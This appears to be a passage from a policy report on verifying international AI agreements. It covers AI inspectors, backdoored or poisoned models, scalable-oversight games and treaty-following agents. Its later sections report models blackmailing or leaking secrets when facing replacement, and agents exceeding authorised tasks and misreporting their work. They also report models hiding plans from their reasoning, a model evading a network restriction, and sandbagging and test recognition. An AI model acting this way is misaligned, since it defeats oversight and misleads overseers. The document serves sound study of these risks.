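The experiments give some support to this approach. Access to the data was decisive in the auditing game, and when Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate samples of training conversations, it picked out the planted ones even when they were a small share of the data, though its precision fell as that share shrank. About 3% of the conversations were planted in the most diluted mixture, so a random sample of 100 would include at least one 96% of the time. At 0.1%, the chance is below 10%. Lamerton and Roger cite work in which about 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, so the two sides would have to screen every document rather than a sample.

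Screening can still miss harmful data if each item looks harmless on its own. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which models picked up traits from innocuous-looking examples, or backdoors from individually benign ones. A model can also develop aims that neither side intended, even if nobody tampers with it. Controlling training therefore prevents some of the most dangerous kinds of tampering, especially with the random numbers and the weights, but the finished model still needs an audit.

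This control also has to cover all of training. The two sides could save money by starting from an existing open model and training only the last stage together, but they would inherit anything its developer had hidden in it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Training from scratch avoids inheriting a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues' remedy assumes a standard procedure that both sides understand. Training a leading model takes expertise that neither rival is likely to share, so a jointly trained inspector would probably be less capable than the best models in the laboratories it inspects.

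## What happens when the inspected side has the more capable AI?

An honest inspector can still miss a violation that a more capable AI has helped to hide. How badly it is outmatched depends on three capability gaps:

- the **gap between states**, meaning the difference between the best models in each country;
- the **release gap**, between the models a laboratory has released and the ones it uses internally;
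- the **inspection gap**, between the inspecting model and the model it has to judge, or the model that helped prepare the evidence.

The inspection gap matters most, and it can be wider than the other two. An inspecting model that both sides can examine would probably be an open model, whose weights anyone can download, while the laboratory could prepare its records with its best internal model. If the open model is four months behind the best released models, and those are six months behind the internal model, the inspection gap is ten months, even if the two states have equally capable AI.

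### How large the gaps are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on its index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month estimate counts an open model as caught up once it is no longer significantly worse than an earlier leader. If the open model has to score higher than that leader, the lag is six months.

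Even that may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's comparison is also only a rough guide to the gap between states. The strongest open models in its data were Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, but either country may have better unreleased models.

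An inspector needs particular skills more than a high average. Of the skills that evaluators measure regularly, cyber skill is probably the closest to searching a rival's code for hidden functions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that two recent Chinese open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, the better of the two, lagged by four months on 70 short tasks and by almost seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and its figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

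In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put open models' lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months. Epoch used different tests and a newer open model, so its estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American evaluation in which another Chinese model set a record for open models but remained well behind the leading American models.

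The release gap is the hardest to measure. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), but one case from 2023 is weak evidence about laboratories today. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives a reason to expect the gap to widen: a company may hesitate to release a model that speeds up AI research, because its competitors would benefit. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half thought companies would keep such models internal, and a fifth thought they would release them. The newest unreleased models may also be especially hard to assess, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

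Outsiders can measure the release gap if companies give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that runs without human knowledge. The exercise is a useful precedent for inspection, but it relied on each company to say which model was its best, and a state hiding its best model would name a weaker one.

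The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in ability. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* points out that two months of inside knowledge could cover much more progress once AI research accelerates. An inspector that stayed four months behind could then fall further behind in ability.

### Games between weaker and stronger models

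Research on scalable oversight studies how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against one another in four games. In each, a "Guard" tries to prevent or detect something and a "Houdini" tries to get away with it. They rated every model in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess. A Guard rated *E*_G beats a Houdini rated *E*_H with probability

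*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. A Guard rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise with general ability, then level off once the model played perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern. The leveling off matters for inspection because a task with a low ceiling, such as comparing two hashes, gives the more capable side no advantage.

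The four oversight games were harder. The last column estimates the Guard's success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group, by discussion and voting | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | Guard | 51.7% |
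| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a short program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, so debate is less of an exception than it looks. A 400-point Elo gap is also very wide, since it means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. Epoch's index uses a different scale, so these percentages don't apply directly to a four-month lag.

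The percentages come from lines fitted to the results, and they assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so three checks that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time.

Backdoor Code most resembles an inspection, and its results are less discouraging for the inspector than the table suggests. More capable Houdinis did better mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker Houdinis. Even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% estimate. The estimate may depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models that played.

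### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Several later experiments tested debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges answered questions about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Human accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single adviser argued for one answer instead, it barely changed, from 51% to 49%.

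AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve a panel's accuracy. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, so a panel of copies of one model would be a poor safeguard.

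*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging. On programming problems, debate beat one-sided advice by 0.140 on the study's scoring scale. When the experimenters replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters, the advantage shrank to 0.033, mainly because the better judge needed less help. These results conflict less with Carro's than they seem to, because the study compares debate with one-sided advice, whereas Carro and colleagues compare a judge's answers before and after the debate. Programs may also be easier for a weak judge to check than claims about little-known technology.

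The weakest judges can do better with formats other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they did 6.3% better when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when the advisers debated, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. This result comes from one pair of advising models. Working together also suits a treaty badly, because a laboratory that had broken the rules would have no reason to resolve the disagreement honestly.

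*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models to convince a judge. With an extra rebuttal, a weakened judge became almost as accurate as a normal judge without one. A model trained without an opponent learned tricks such as impersonation and writing that the judge was already convinced.

By default, an inspection would produce one-sided advice, because the laboratory's own model would explain the records and the inspector would have to decide whether to believe it. These results favour giving the inspector an advocate that argues that a violation occurred. However, Carro's debaters were copies of the same model, whereas the weaker state has no model as strong as the laboratory's. Carro and colleagues also cite a finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

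### From a game to an inspection

Some features of the games make oversight look too easy. The backdoors were in short, single-file programs and were often obvious to people, while a laboratory has thousands of files and months to prepare. Engels and colleagues also only prompted their models to play the adversary, whereas a government that meant to cheat could train a model to deceive the inspector.

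In other ways a real inspector would be better off than a Guard, which has only the program's text. An inspector can also compare code with power records, re-run jobs and ask human colleagues for help. The violator also has to avoid detection for as long as the secret project lasts. If each inspection had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, three inspections would together have a 27% chance, just above the 25% that the compliance condition required in the earlier example. But a trick that works on a model once will probably work on it again. Using a different inspecting model on each visit would make the chances more independent.

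The games are therefore better evidence about which tasks favour an inspector than about how often one would succeed. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight tasks in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does. Treaty negotiators could likewise choose rules that are easy to check, even if harder-to-check rules would describe the danger better.

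### When a model can recognise a test

An agreement that limited what models may do would require testing them, and passing a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2025 that some of their models had written in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. Such remarks don't prove that a model changed its behaviour, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

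Suppose state B thinks there is a 10% chance that state A's AI agents will break a rule in one of every five situations where they could. B sets up 20 such situations and sees no violation. If the agents can't recognise a test, that result should lower B's estimate from 10% to about 0.1%. If they recognise nine tests out of ten and behave well in those, it should fall only to about 7%. If they always recognise a test, B's estimate should stay at 10%. More tests of the same kind may not help, because an agent that has learned the style of one test can probably recognise the rest.

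A could order an intent-aligned model to do badly whenever B tests it for a banned ability, even if the model has no aims of its own. Better control over AI would make the model follow that order more reliably.

Re-running past work avoids part of the problem. If an inspector picks a job in June that the model did in March, the model could not have singled out that job for better behaviour. If the laboratory recorded the work at the time, as with the hashes described earlier, it also can't make the model's behaviour look better afterwards. But re-running shows only what the model did, so it would miss any ability that A has kept in reserve.

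### Using AI to hide a violation

A capable AI could help hide a project. It could divide banned research into pieces that each look harmless, write the plans and messages that an innocent project would have produced, and predict which records an inspector would ask for. It could also do tasks that would otherwise require telling more people the secret. The experiments with backdoors and trained persuaders test parts of this, but not whether a model could keep a false account of a whole laboratory consistent for months.

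That consistency would be difficult even for a very capable system, because it can't change what other people have already recorded. If the laboratory invents a plan in which a group of chips was idle in April, that plan has to match the power company's bills, the hashes of network traffic and the staff's memories. Each false record adds another chance of a contradiction. The danger is greatest for work that leaves few outside records, such as a small group testing ideas on a modest number of chips.

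Successful cheating can also make later cheating easier. If the secret project produces a better model, that model can help hide the next stage, while the inspector's model stays within the agreement's limits. Inspections in the first months after a violation may therefore matter more than later ones. Hidden progress also gives rivals a reason to keep racing.

### Checking can be easier than finding

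An inspector can sometimes check a system more capable than itself, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number can be extremely hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Carro and colleagues describe theoretical work that uses the same asymmetry in debate, where two powerful systems compete to convince a judge that does far less computation.

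Parts of an inspection have this form. If a laboratory supplies the snapshots from a training run, the inspector has something to re-run, however clever the training method was. A violation can also be easy to confirm once somebody points to the right line of code. Compliance is harder to confirm, because it means that nothing banned exists anywhere, and usually no single piece of evidence proves this. A dishonest system can also give an argument so tangled that the judge can't find the false step. Carro and colleagues mention a newer debate method designed to reduce this problem, but an inspector can't rely on it until it works on messy records as well as in theory.

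### Physical traces and hidden efficiency

A capability gap weakens checks on large data centres the least, because ten thousand chips need electricity and cooling however capable the AI is. It weakens checks on software violations more, and Wasil and colleagues identify such violations as a limit of monitoring from outside.

The gap can also hide algorithmic progress that weakens a cap on training compute. If A's AI has secretly made training ten times as efficient, A could build a dangerous system at a declared site without exceeding the cap. The sensors would all be accurate, but B's estimate of what the chips could do would be out of date. A lower cap would leave a margin for hidden progress, but it would also stop more harmless work.

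### Making the inspected side prove its case

An agreement could also require the laboratory to show that it complied. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal as a breach of procedure. The same rule could cover work that the inspector can't understand. If the inspector's model can't understand a program, the laboratory would have to simplify it, explain it, or stop using it.

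This would remove the advantage of being obscure, but it would also catch honest researchers. A compliant laboratory that can explain 98% of its projects to the inspector's satisfaction would have only a 45% chance of explaining every project in a random sample of 40. The stronger side would bear most of the burden, since its most advanced work would be the hardest to explain. Responding to an unexplained project with Cankaya's series of increasing disclosures would be milder than imposing a penalty, but it might expose the secrets that the AI inspector was meant to protect.

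A rival could also mistake a refusal to reveal unrelated secrets for a sign of guilt, as happened with Iraq. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't stop convincing lies either, and a laboratory with the better AI is better placed to write an explanation that the inspector's model will accept. The rule works best when the laboratory has to produce something it can't easily invent, such as a job that gives the declared result when re-run.

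### Borrowing the stronger side's model

The stronger side could lend the inspector its best model, which would remove the inspector's disadvantage in capability. Bucknall and colleagues explain that a leading state might refuse because cooperation could improve its rival's abilities relative to its own. Running the model in a sealed environment would reduce this risk, because the inspector would receive the model's verdicts but not its weights. The stronger side could also lend an older model, which would reduce the inspector's disadvantage but not remove it.

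B's greater difficulty would be trusting the lent model. It might have a backdoor or a secret loyalty to A, and B could check for these only with its own weaker models. B could plant invented violations in the files to see whether the lent model reported them, but the model might recognise the test. Vetting it with a chain of progressively stronger models would face the low success rates that Engels and colleagues estimated.

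B could still use the lent model to search for leads. When it flags a suspicious program, B's own model and experts can examine that program and decide for themselves. A report that it found nothing is harder to trust, because a model loyal to A would report the same thing after a violation, and B could confirm the report only by repeating the whole search.

A competitor of the inspected laboratory with a model about as capable would be a better lender, because it would gain from exposing a violation. But B might not find such a competitor outside the laboratory's country. The strongest models in Epoch's data all came from American companies, so if B were China inspecting an American laboratory, the competitor would answer to the same government as the laboratory.

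## Can states bind their own AI agents to an agreement?

Inspectors find violations only after they happen. States could also try to prevent violations by building AI agents that refuse to carry them out. Human officials already provide some of this protection, because a government that wants to breach a treaty has to find people who will do it and keep quiet.

### From law-following to treaty-following

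*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a domestic version of the idea, in which a loyal agent refuses illegal orders. Its opposite is the "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever it expects its principal to benefit and get away with it. A skilled henchman avoids crimes that others could easily trace to its principal, so a clean record is little evidence of how it would act unobserved.

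Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating laws into computer code, one rule at a time. O'Keefe and colleagues instead rely on language models to read ordinary legal text, keep up with changes in the law and consult lawyers about hard cases. They are unsure which laws AI agents should obey and might let them take some legal risk, but they think the case for requiring obedience is strongest where agents replace government officials. *The Law-Following AI Framework* traces the principle behind the proposal to the law on human agents, which has always assumed that they keep their own duty to obey the law. This stops principals from profiting when others break the law for them.

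*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by LawAI, extends the proposal to agreements between states. It combines an AI agent, made up of a model, its tools and supporting software, with an "AI-guiding treaty". The treaty's text sets fixed limits on which goals the agent may accept from its government and how it may pursue them. The agent must check whether an action is lawful, because an agent that weighed only the consequences of a breach for its government would still break the treaty when the benefits were greater.

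Ordinary enforcement relies on penalties. *Article IX*, from a draft treaty restricting AI research, would have each state create or empower an agency to tell researchers what is forbidden and penalise those who do it anyway. Penalties deter people because they have careers and freedom to lose, but developers would have to build the restriction into an AI agent.

Since AI agents can read very long documents, an AI-guiding treaty could be far more detailed than an ordinary one, with separate rules for a single data centre or military base. Negotiators might not agree on that much detail, and a longer text is more likely to contain contradictions. The text wouldn't have to bind the states legally, because two governments could sign a non-binding statement and have their agents treat it as binding. Companies could write a similar set of rules for their own models.

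### One order, from instruction to refusal

The agreement in the earlier inspection example lets AI agents fix bugs and test models for safety, but requires a person to approve each experiment aimed at making the next model more capable. Suppose an official in state A tells an agent at a government laboratory to cut the cost of training by a fifth and to run whatever tests it needs overnight without waiting for anyone.

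*Treaty-Following AI* describes a procedure in which the agent first writes out its reasoning about whether the goal or any step towards it could breach the treaty. Fixing a bug that wastes computing time is clearly allowed, but testing a new training method may not be. The agent finds the rule on experiments and lists its plausible meanings. On a narrow reading, "more capable" refers to what a model can do, so lowering the cost needs no approval. On a broad reading, lowering the cost does need approval, because the laboratory could spend the savings on a larger model.

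A would prefer the narrow reading of the rule and its rival, B, the broad one, and neither is absurd. If the text doesn't settle the matter, the agent consults other sources, such as earlier rulings, and estimates how likely its plan is to be a breach. The treaty sets the highest acceptable risk. If that limit is 10% and the agent's estimate is 60%, the agent refuses to test the new method, offers to fix the bugs, and asks for a person's approval for the rest. It records the order, the rule, both readings and its decision. If the laboratory gives B a hash of that record at once, A can't rewrite the record before an inspection without detection.

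The risk limit is hard to set because a busy agent makes tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. If 1,000 of them each carried an independent 5% risk of breach, the agent would commit about 50 breaches a year while staying within its limit. If all 1,000 depended on the meaning of the same disputed word, the agent would breach the agreement either 1,000 times or not at all.

Splitting up the work is another problem, because if one agent designs the experiment, another writes the code and a third runs it, each could conclude that its own part was lawful and that any breach was somebody else's. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* also warns that actions that are harmless when people take them can do damage at machine speed and scale. For example, a thousand permitted bug fixes in one night might speed up training as much as a banned experiment would.

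### Whose reading counts?

International law already has rules for interpreting treaties, in Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention has 116 parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the State Department accepts that it records customary rules that apply to all states. The convention doesn't require an interpreter to be human, and the agent's interpretation would govern only its own conduct. The table shows how the main rules apply to the order to cut training costs.

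| What the agent considers | How it could bear on the order |
|---|---|
| The ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith | "More capable" usually describes abilities, which favours A |
| The context, including the preamble, annexes and related agreements | An annex that listed cheaper training among restricted subjects would favour B |
| The treaty's object and purpose | A stated aim of slowing AI progress would favour B |
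| Later agreements between the parties, and how they have applied the treaty | If both sides had long let agents cut costs without approval, this would favour A |
| Other relevant international law that applies between the parties | Probably little help here |
| Negotiating records, if the meaning is still unclear or the result absurd | A deleted sentence about costs could help either side |

An honest agent could work through all of this and still find two defensible answers. Governments will probably want their agents to choose the answer that suits them, as their lawyers would, rather than look for the better one, as a neutral judge would. A's and B's agents might therefore follow the same text differently. Common training methods also encourage models to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might favour the reading its government prefers without anyone ordering it to.

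States could also plant forgeries online to mislead an agent that learns from the internet how the parties have applied a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* cites 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least 33% of the time. The parties could defend against this by limiting their agents to an authenticated archive of agreements, rulings and official statements.

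States could also define difficult terms in the treaty itself, since the convention lets parties give words a special meaning. "Aimed at" is a poor choice for a rule on AI agents because, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes, legal ideas about intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI. A rule requiring approval for any change to the training code of a model above a certain size would depend less on purpose, though it would also delay harmless repairs.

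Alternatively, the treaty could name a tribunal whose rulings all the agents must follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arose, giving agents precedents to apply. The law of the sea has a specialised tribunal. But states sometimes turn against such bodies. The World Trade Organization's appeals body came to play a much larger part in interpreting trade rules than the founding treaty formally gave it, and its role became contested.

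A tribunal is also slower than software, so agents would need a rule on whether to stop or continue while a case was pending, and either option could be abused. If they had to stop, B could hold up A's work by raising one dispute after another. If they could continue, A could finish the experiment before the ruling.

### Why would a state give up control?

A fully obedient agent will breach a treaty when its government orders it to, so it gives a rival state no assurance. A treaty-following agent gives some assurance because its government has given up part of its control. The rival gains nothing from this restriction if the government can secretly switch it off. But if the government can never switch it off, its agents might refuse an urgent order in a crisis, perhaps because they have misread the treaty.

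One compromise would be to let A release its agents only by openly withdrawing from the treaty. If withdrawal required three months' notice, for example, B would have time to respond, and A would keep its right to leave. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves the rules for withdrawal open. The agents would also need a reliable way to recognise a genuine notice. Otherwise, an official could release them with a forged one.

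The main reason to accept this loss of control is that henchmen could make even an honest government untrustworthy. A henchman might violate a treaty without being told to, because it judged that its government would benefit. A rival would find it hard to tell whether the government had ordered the violation, and would probably assume that it had. An honest government couldn't prove otherwise, and a dishonest one would also deny giving the order.

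Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is cheating. Over a year, a cheating government has a 60% chance of causing a violation that B notices, and an honest government with henchmen has a 20% chance of causing one by accident. If B sees a violation, it should raise its estimate that A is cheating to 25%. If binding its agents reduced an honest government's chance of an accidental violation to 1%, B should raise its estimate to 87% instead. A violation would then be stronger evidence of cheating, but this benefit depends on B knowing that an honest A has bound its agents.

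Binding AI agents to an agreement could also reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which would ease the transparency-security trade-off. It might help with Fearon's commitment problem too. A leading state could promise to share the benefits of AI with a weaker one, but the weaker state may doubt that the leader will keep its promise once the gap between them has grown. Breaking the promise would be harder if the leader's own agents handled the transfer of benefits and refused to stop it.

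Governments may want bound agents for domestic reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that officials with AI henchmen could abuse power more easily than officials who depend on human staff. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them state power. A state that had done this would already have much of the technology that a treaty needs. But domestic law and a treaty could conflict, so its agents would need a rule for which takes precedence.

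### A second, unbound agent

A government could sign the treaty, bind the agents that everyone can see and keep an unrestricted copy. This would make a limit on individual cyberattacks very hard to enforce, since one agent on a few chips might be enough to carry one out. Automating AI research requires many agents and a lot of computing for experiments, so the chip registers and searches described earlier would have a better chance of exposing it. But binding the agents at declared sites, even perfectly, would not help those searches find a hidden site.

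Which agents the treaty covers is also a legal question. If it covered only the agents of A's defence ministry, another ministry could give the banned order to its own agents, and even if it covered every government agent, a private company could do the work. *Treaty-Following AI* focuses on agents that states deploy, but suggests two ways to cover other agents. The treaty could oblige each state to require treaty-following agents from its companies, or hold the state responsible for any violation by an agent operating from its territory. The second would give governments a strong reason to police their companies, but a state that secretly wanted the violation could still blame a company.

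Even incomplete coverage would make cheating less convenient. If a government's ordinary work depended on bound agents, a secret project would need its own models, computers and trusted staff. It would also have to keep its requests away from the bound agents, because they would refuse to help and would record the requests.

### Retraining, and proof of what is running

A could also retrain the agent after it has passed every test and the agreement is signed. A hash would detect this if B could be sure it came from the machine doing the work. The sealed computers described earlier are one way to give B that assurance for a single inspection. Covering every government agent would require verified hardware throughout A's ministries, including its intelligence agencies, which would bring back much of the intrusion the proposal was meant to avoid.

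The hash would have to cover more than the model's weights, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its tools and the archive it consults. The treaty parties could publish the instructions, but B would still need proof that A's agents were using the published version.

A could also leave the certified agent untouched and lie to it. For example, an official could enter a false record saying that a scientist has approved the overnight experiment. The agent would then run the experiment, even though it was applying the treaty correctly to the information it had. Digital signatures would make the approval harder to forge, but they wouldn't prove that the scientist had read the request or that A hadn't told the scientist to approve everything.

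Certifying a state's own agents is harder than certifying an AI inspector. A and B could train an inspector together, but A would train its own agents and would be reluctant to let B examine them. A could add a hidden trigger that made an agent ignore the treaty. B could test the agents on difficult cases until it was satisfied with their decisions, but, as with an inspector, it might miss the trigger, or the agents might recognise the tests.

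Certification would have to be repeated for new versions of an agent. *Treaty-Following AI* considers requiring agents that work on AI research to make sure that their successors also follow the treaty. Most states would probably refuse to give agents the network access and authority this would require, and an agent with aims of its own could misuse them. The article also suggests connecting all agents to a certified server, which could compare random samples of their legal judgments with those of an independent agent. The server might also block plans that broke the treaty, but it would have no effect on an agent that never connected to it.

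### Is the agent's act the state's act?

If a bound agent breaks the treaty anyway, its government might blame the software and deny responsibility. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out rules in 2001 for deciding which acts count as a state's own. Under these rules, a state's acts include those of its organs and of other bodies with government authority, even when the organs or bodies exceed their powers or disobey instructions. They also include acts that others commit on the state's instructions or under its control, and acts that the state later adopts as its own.

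It is uncertain whether these rules cover AI agents. The commission's commentary says that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some lawyers conclude that an autonomous system's acts can't qualify. *Treaty-Following AI* answers that "some" human involvement is easy to show, because people choose, instruct and deploy the agents, and governments supply the computing that keeps them running. It recommends treating an agent's acts as the state's without making the agent a legal person, since a separate legal identity would make the state's connection to a breach less direct.

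The parties could avoid the argument by stating in the treaty that each is responsible for its agents' acts. The same clause would close a loophole that an agent might find. An agent skilled in legal reasoning could argue that the treaty binds only states, and that since the agent is neither a state nor an official, it is free to do as it likes.

Legal responsibility doesn't help B find out which agent did what. *How to Count AIs* points out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several running on different models. Some breaches are also harder to detect or trace than others. B would soon notice if A's agents stopped making promised payments, but it might not be able to tell whether they had launched a cyberattack. A breach of the limit on automated research would happen inside A's own networks, so B might not learn of it for a long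 time.

### How well do present agents keep to limits?

Language models have become fairly good at writing legal arguments. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading student contest in international law. The scores ranged from average to superior, and some were nearly perfect. Judges praised the organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. In a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent and hardly at all by sympathetic descriptions of the defendant, which made it more like law students than professional judges. This may be an advantage in an agent meant to apply a tribunal's rulings consistently.

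A plausible answer doesn't prove that the agent followed the required method. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law, which depend on what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method and gave believable answers. Further questioning showed that they had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups, instead of the statements and conduct of governments. A treaty-following agent's log could mislead in the same way. Training can make this worse, because models penalised for openly planning misconduct have sometimes learned to leave the plans out of their written reasoning.

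An agent may also understand a limit and still break it. In tests from 2025, several leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or a change of goals, often after being told directly not to. Malwarebytes' *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) describes simulations by the start-up Emergence AI in which agents told not to commit crimes mostly committed them anyway, though behaviour in an artificial town is weak evidence of how agents would behave in a ministry. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports on tests by AISI in which agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions online.

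The most relevant case is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report, the model went beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests without checking back. It sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and it misreported what it had and hadn't done. If an agent meant to follow a treaty behaved this way, it would break the agreement by exceeding its authorisation, and its false reports would make the record of the breach inaccurate.

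The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within permitted limits. An agent that works around a software error may also try to work around a missing approval. That would explain why a more capable agent could be worse at keeping to a treaty, although OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause.

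None of these accounts gives a failure rate, and the tests concerned users' permissions, not treaties. OpenAI also hadn't built the model mainly to obey a legal text. Still, the case shows that a developer's tests can reveal the problem before release. Mint reports that AISI found an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

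Monitoring can catch an agent that crosses a limit, but people may respond slowly. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. For now, it would be safer to put part of the restriction outside the agent. Software that withheld computing power until it received a valid approval would stop both a disobedient agent and an overpersistent one. But someone would first have to decide which experiments need approval, and A and B disagreed about that.

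## Can AI agents make promises that a rival can check in advance?

An AI agent that follows a treaty reassures a rival only if the rival can tell beforehand how the agent will act. Human leaders can't offer this assurance because nobody can read their intentions, but programs might, since one program can take another's code as input and base its decision on that code. This could help with the hardest form of Fearon's commitment problem, in which the betrayed side doesn't survive to retaliate.

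### Cooperation in a single round

Suppose states A and B each decide once whether to keep to a limit on AI training (cooperate) or break it (defect). The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

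In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other's and then chooses the move. Suppose A's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If B submits the same program, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by replacing the shared program, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Cooperation doesn't depend on reputation or on a later round in which to punish defection. It would also hold if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rose from 5 to 500, because A's program would still defect against a cheat, who would get at most 1.

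Businesses already make conditional promises like this. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. A price cut then wins no customers, so the sellers can all charge the monopoly price. Promises that help rivals cooperate can therefore harm everyone else.

Exact matching is brittle. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space would break it. Rewording the program as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" would also break it, even though the meaning is the same. Two rivals could agree on the text in advance, but then neither could fix a bug without ending the cooperation.

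### Looking for a proof

One fix is to examine what the rival's program will do instead of how its text looks. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. If a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", the theorem says that it can also prove *P* itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the argument, with *P* as the statement that the programs cooperate:

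1. If a proof of *P* exists, the programs will find it and cooperate, so *P* will be true.
2. The formal system can prove step 1 from the programs' code alone.
3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *P*.
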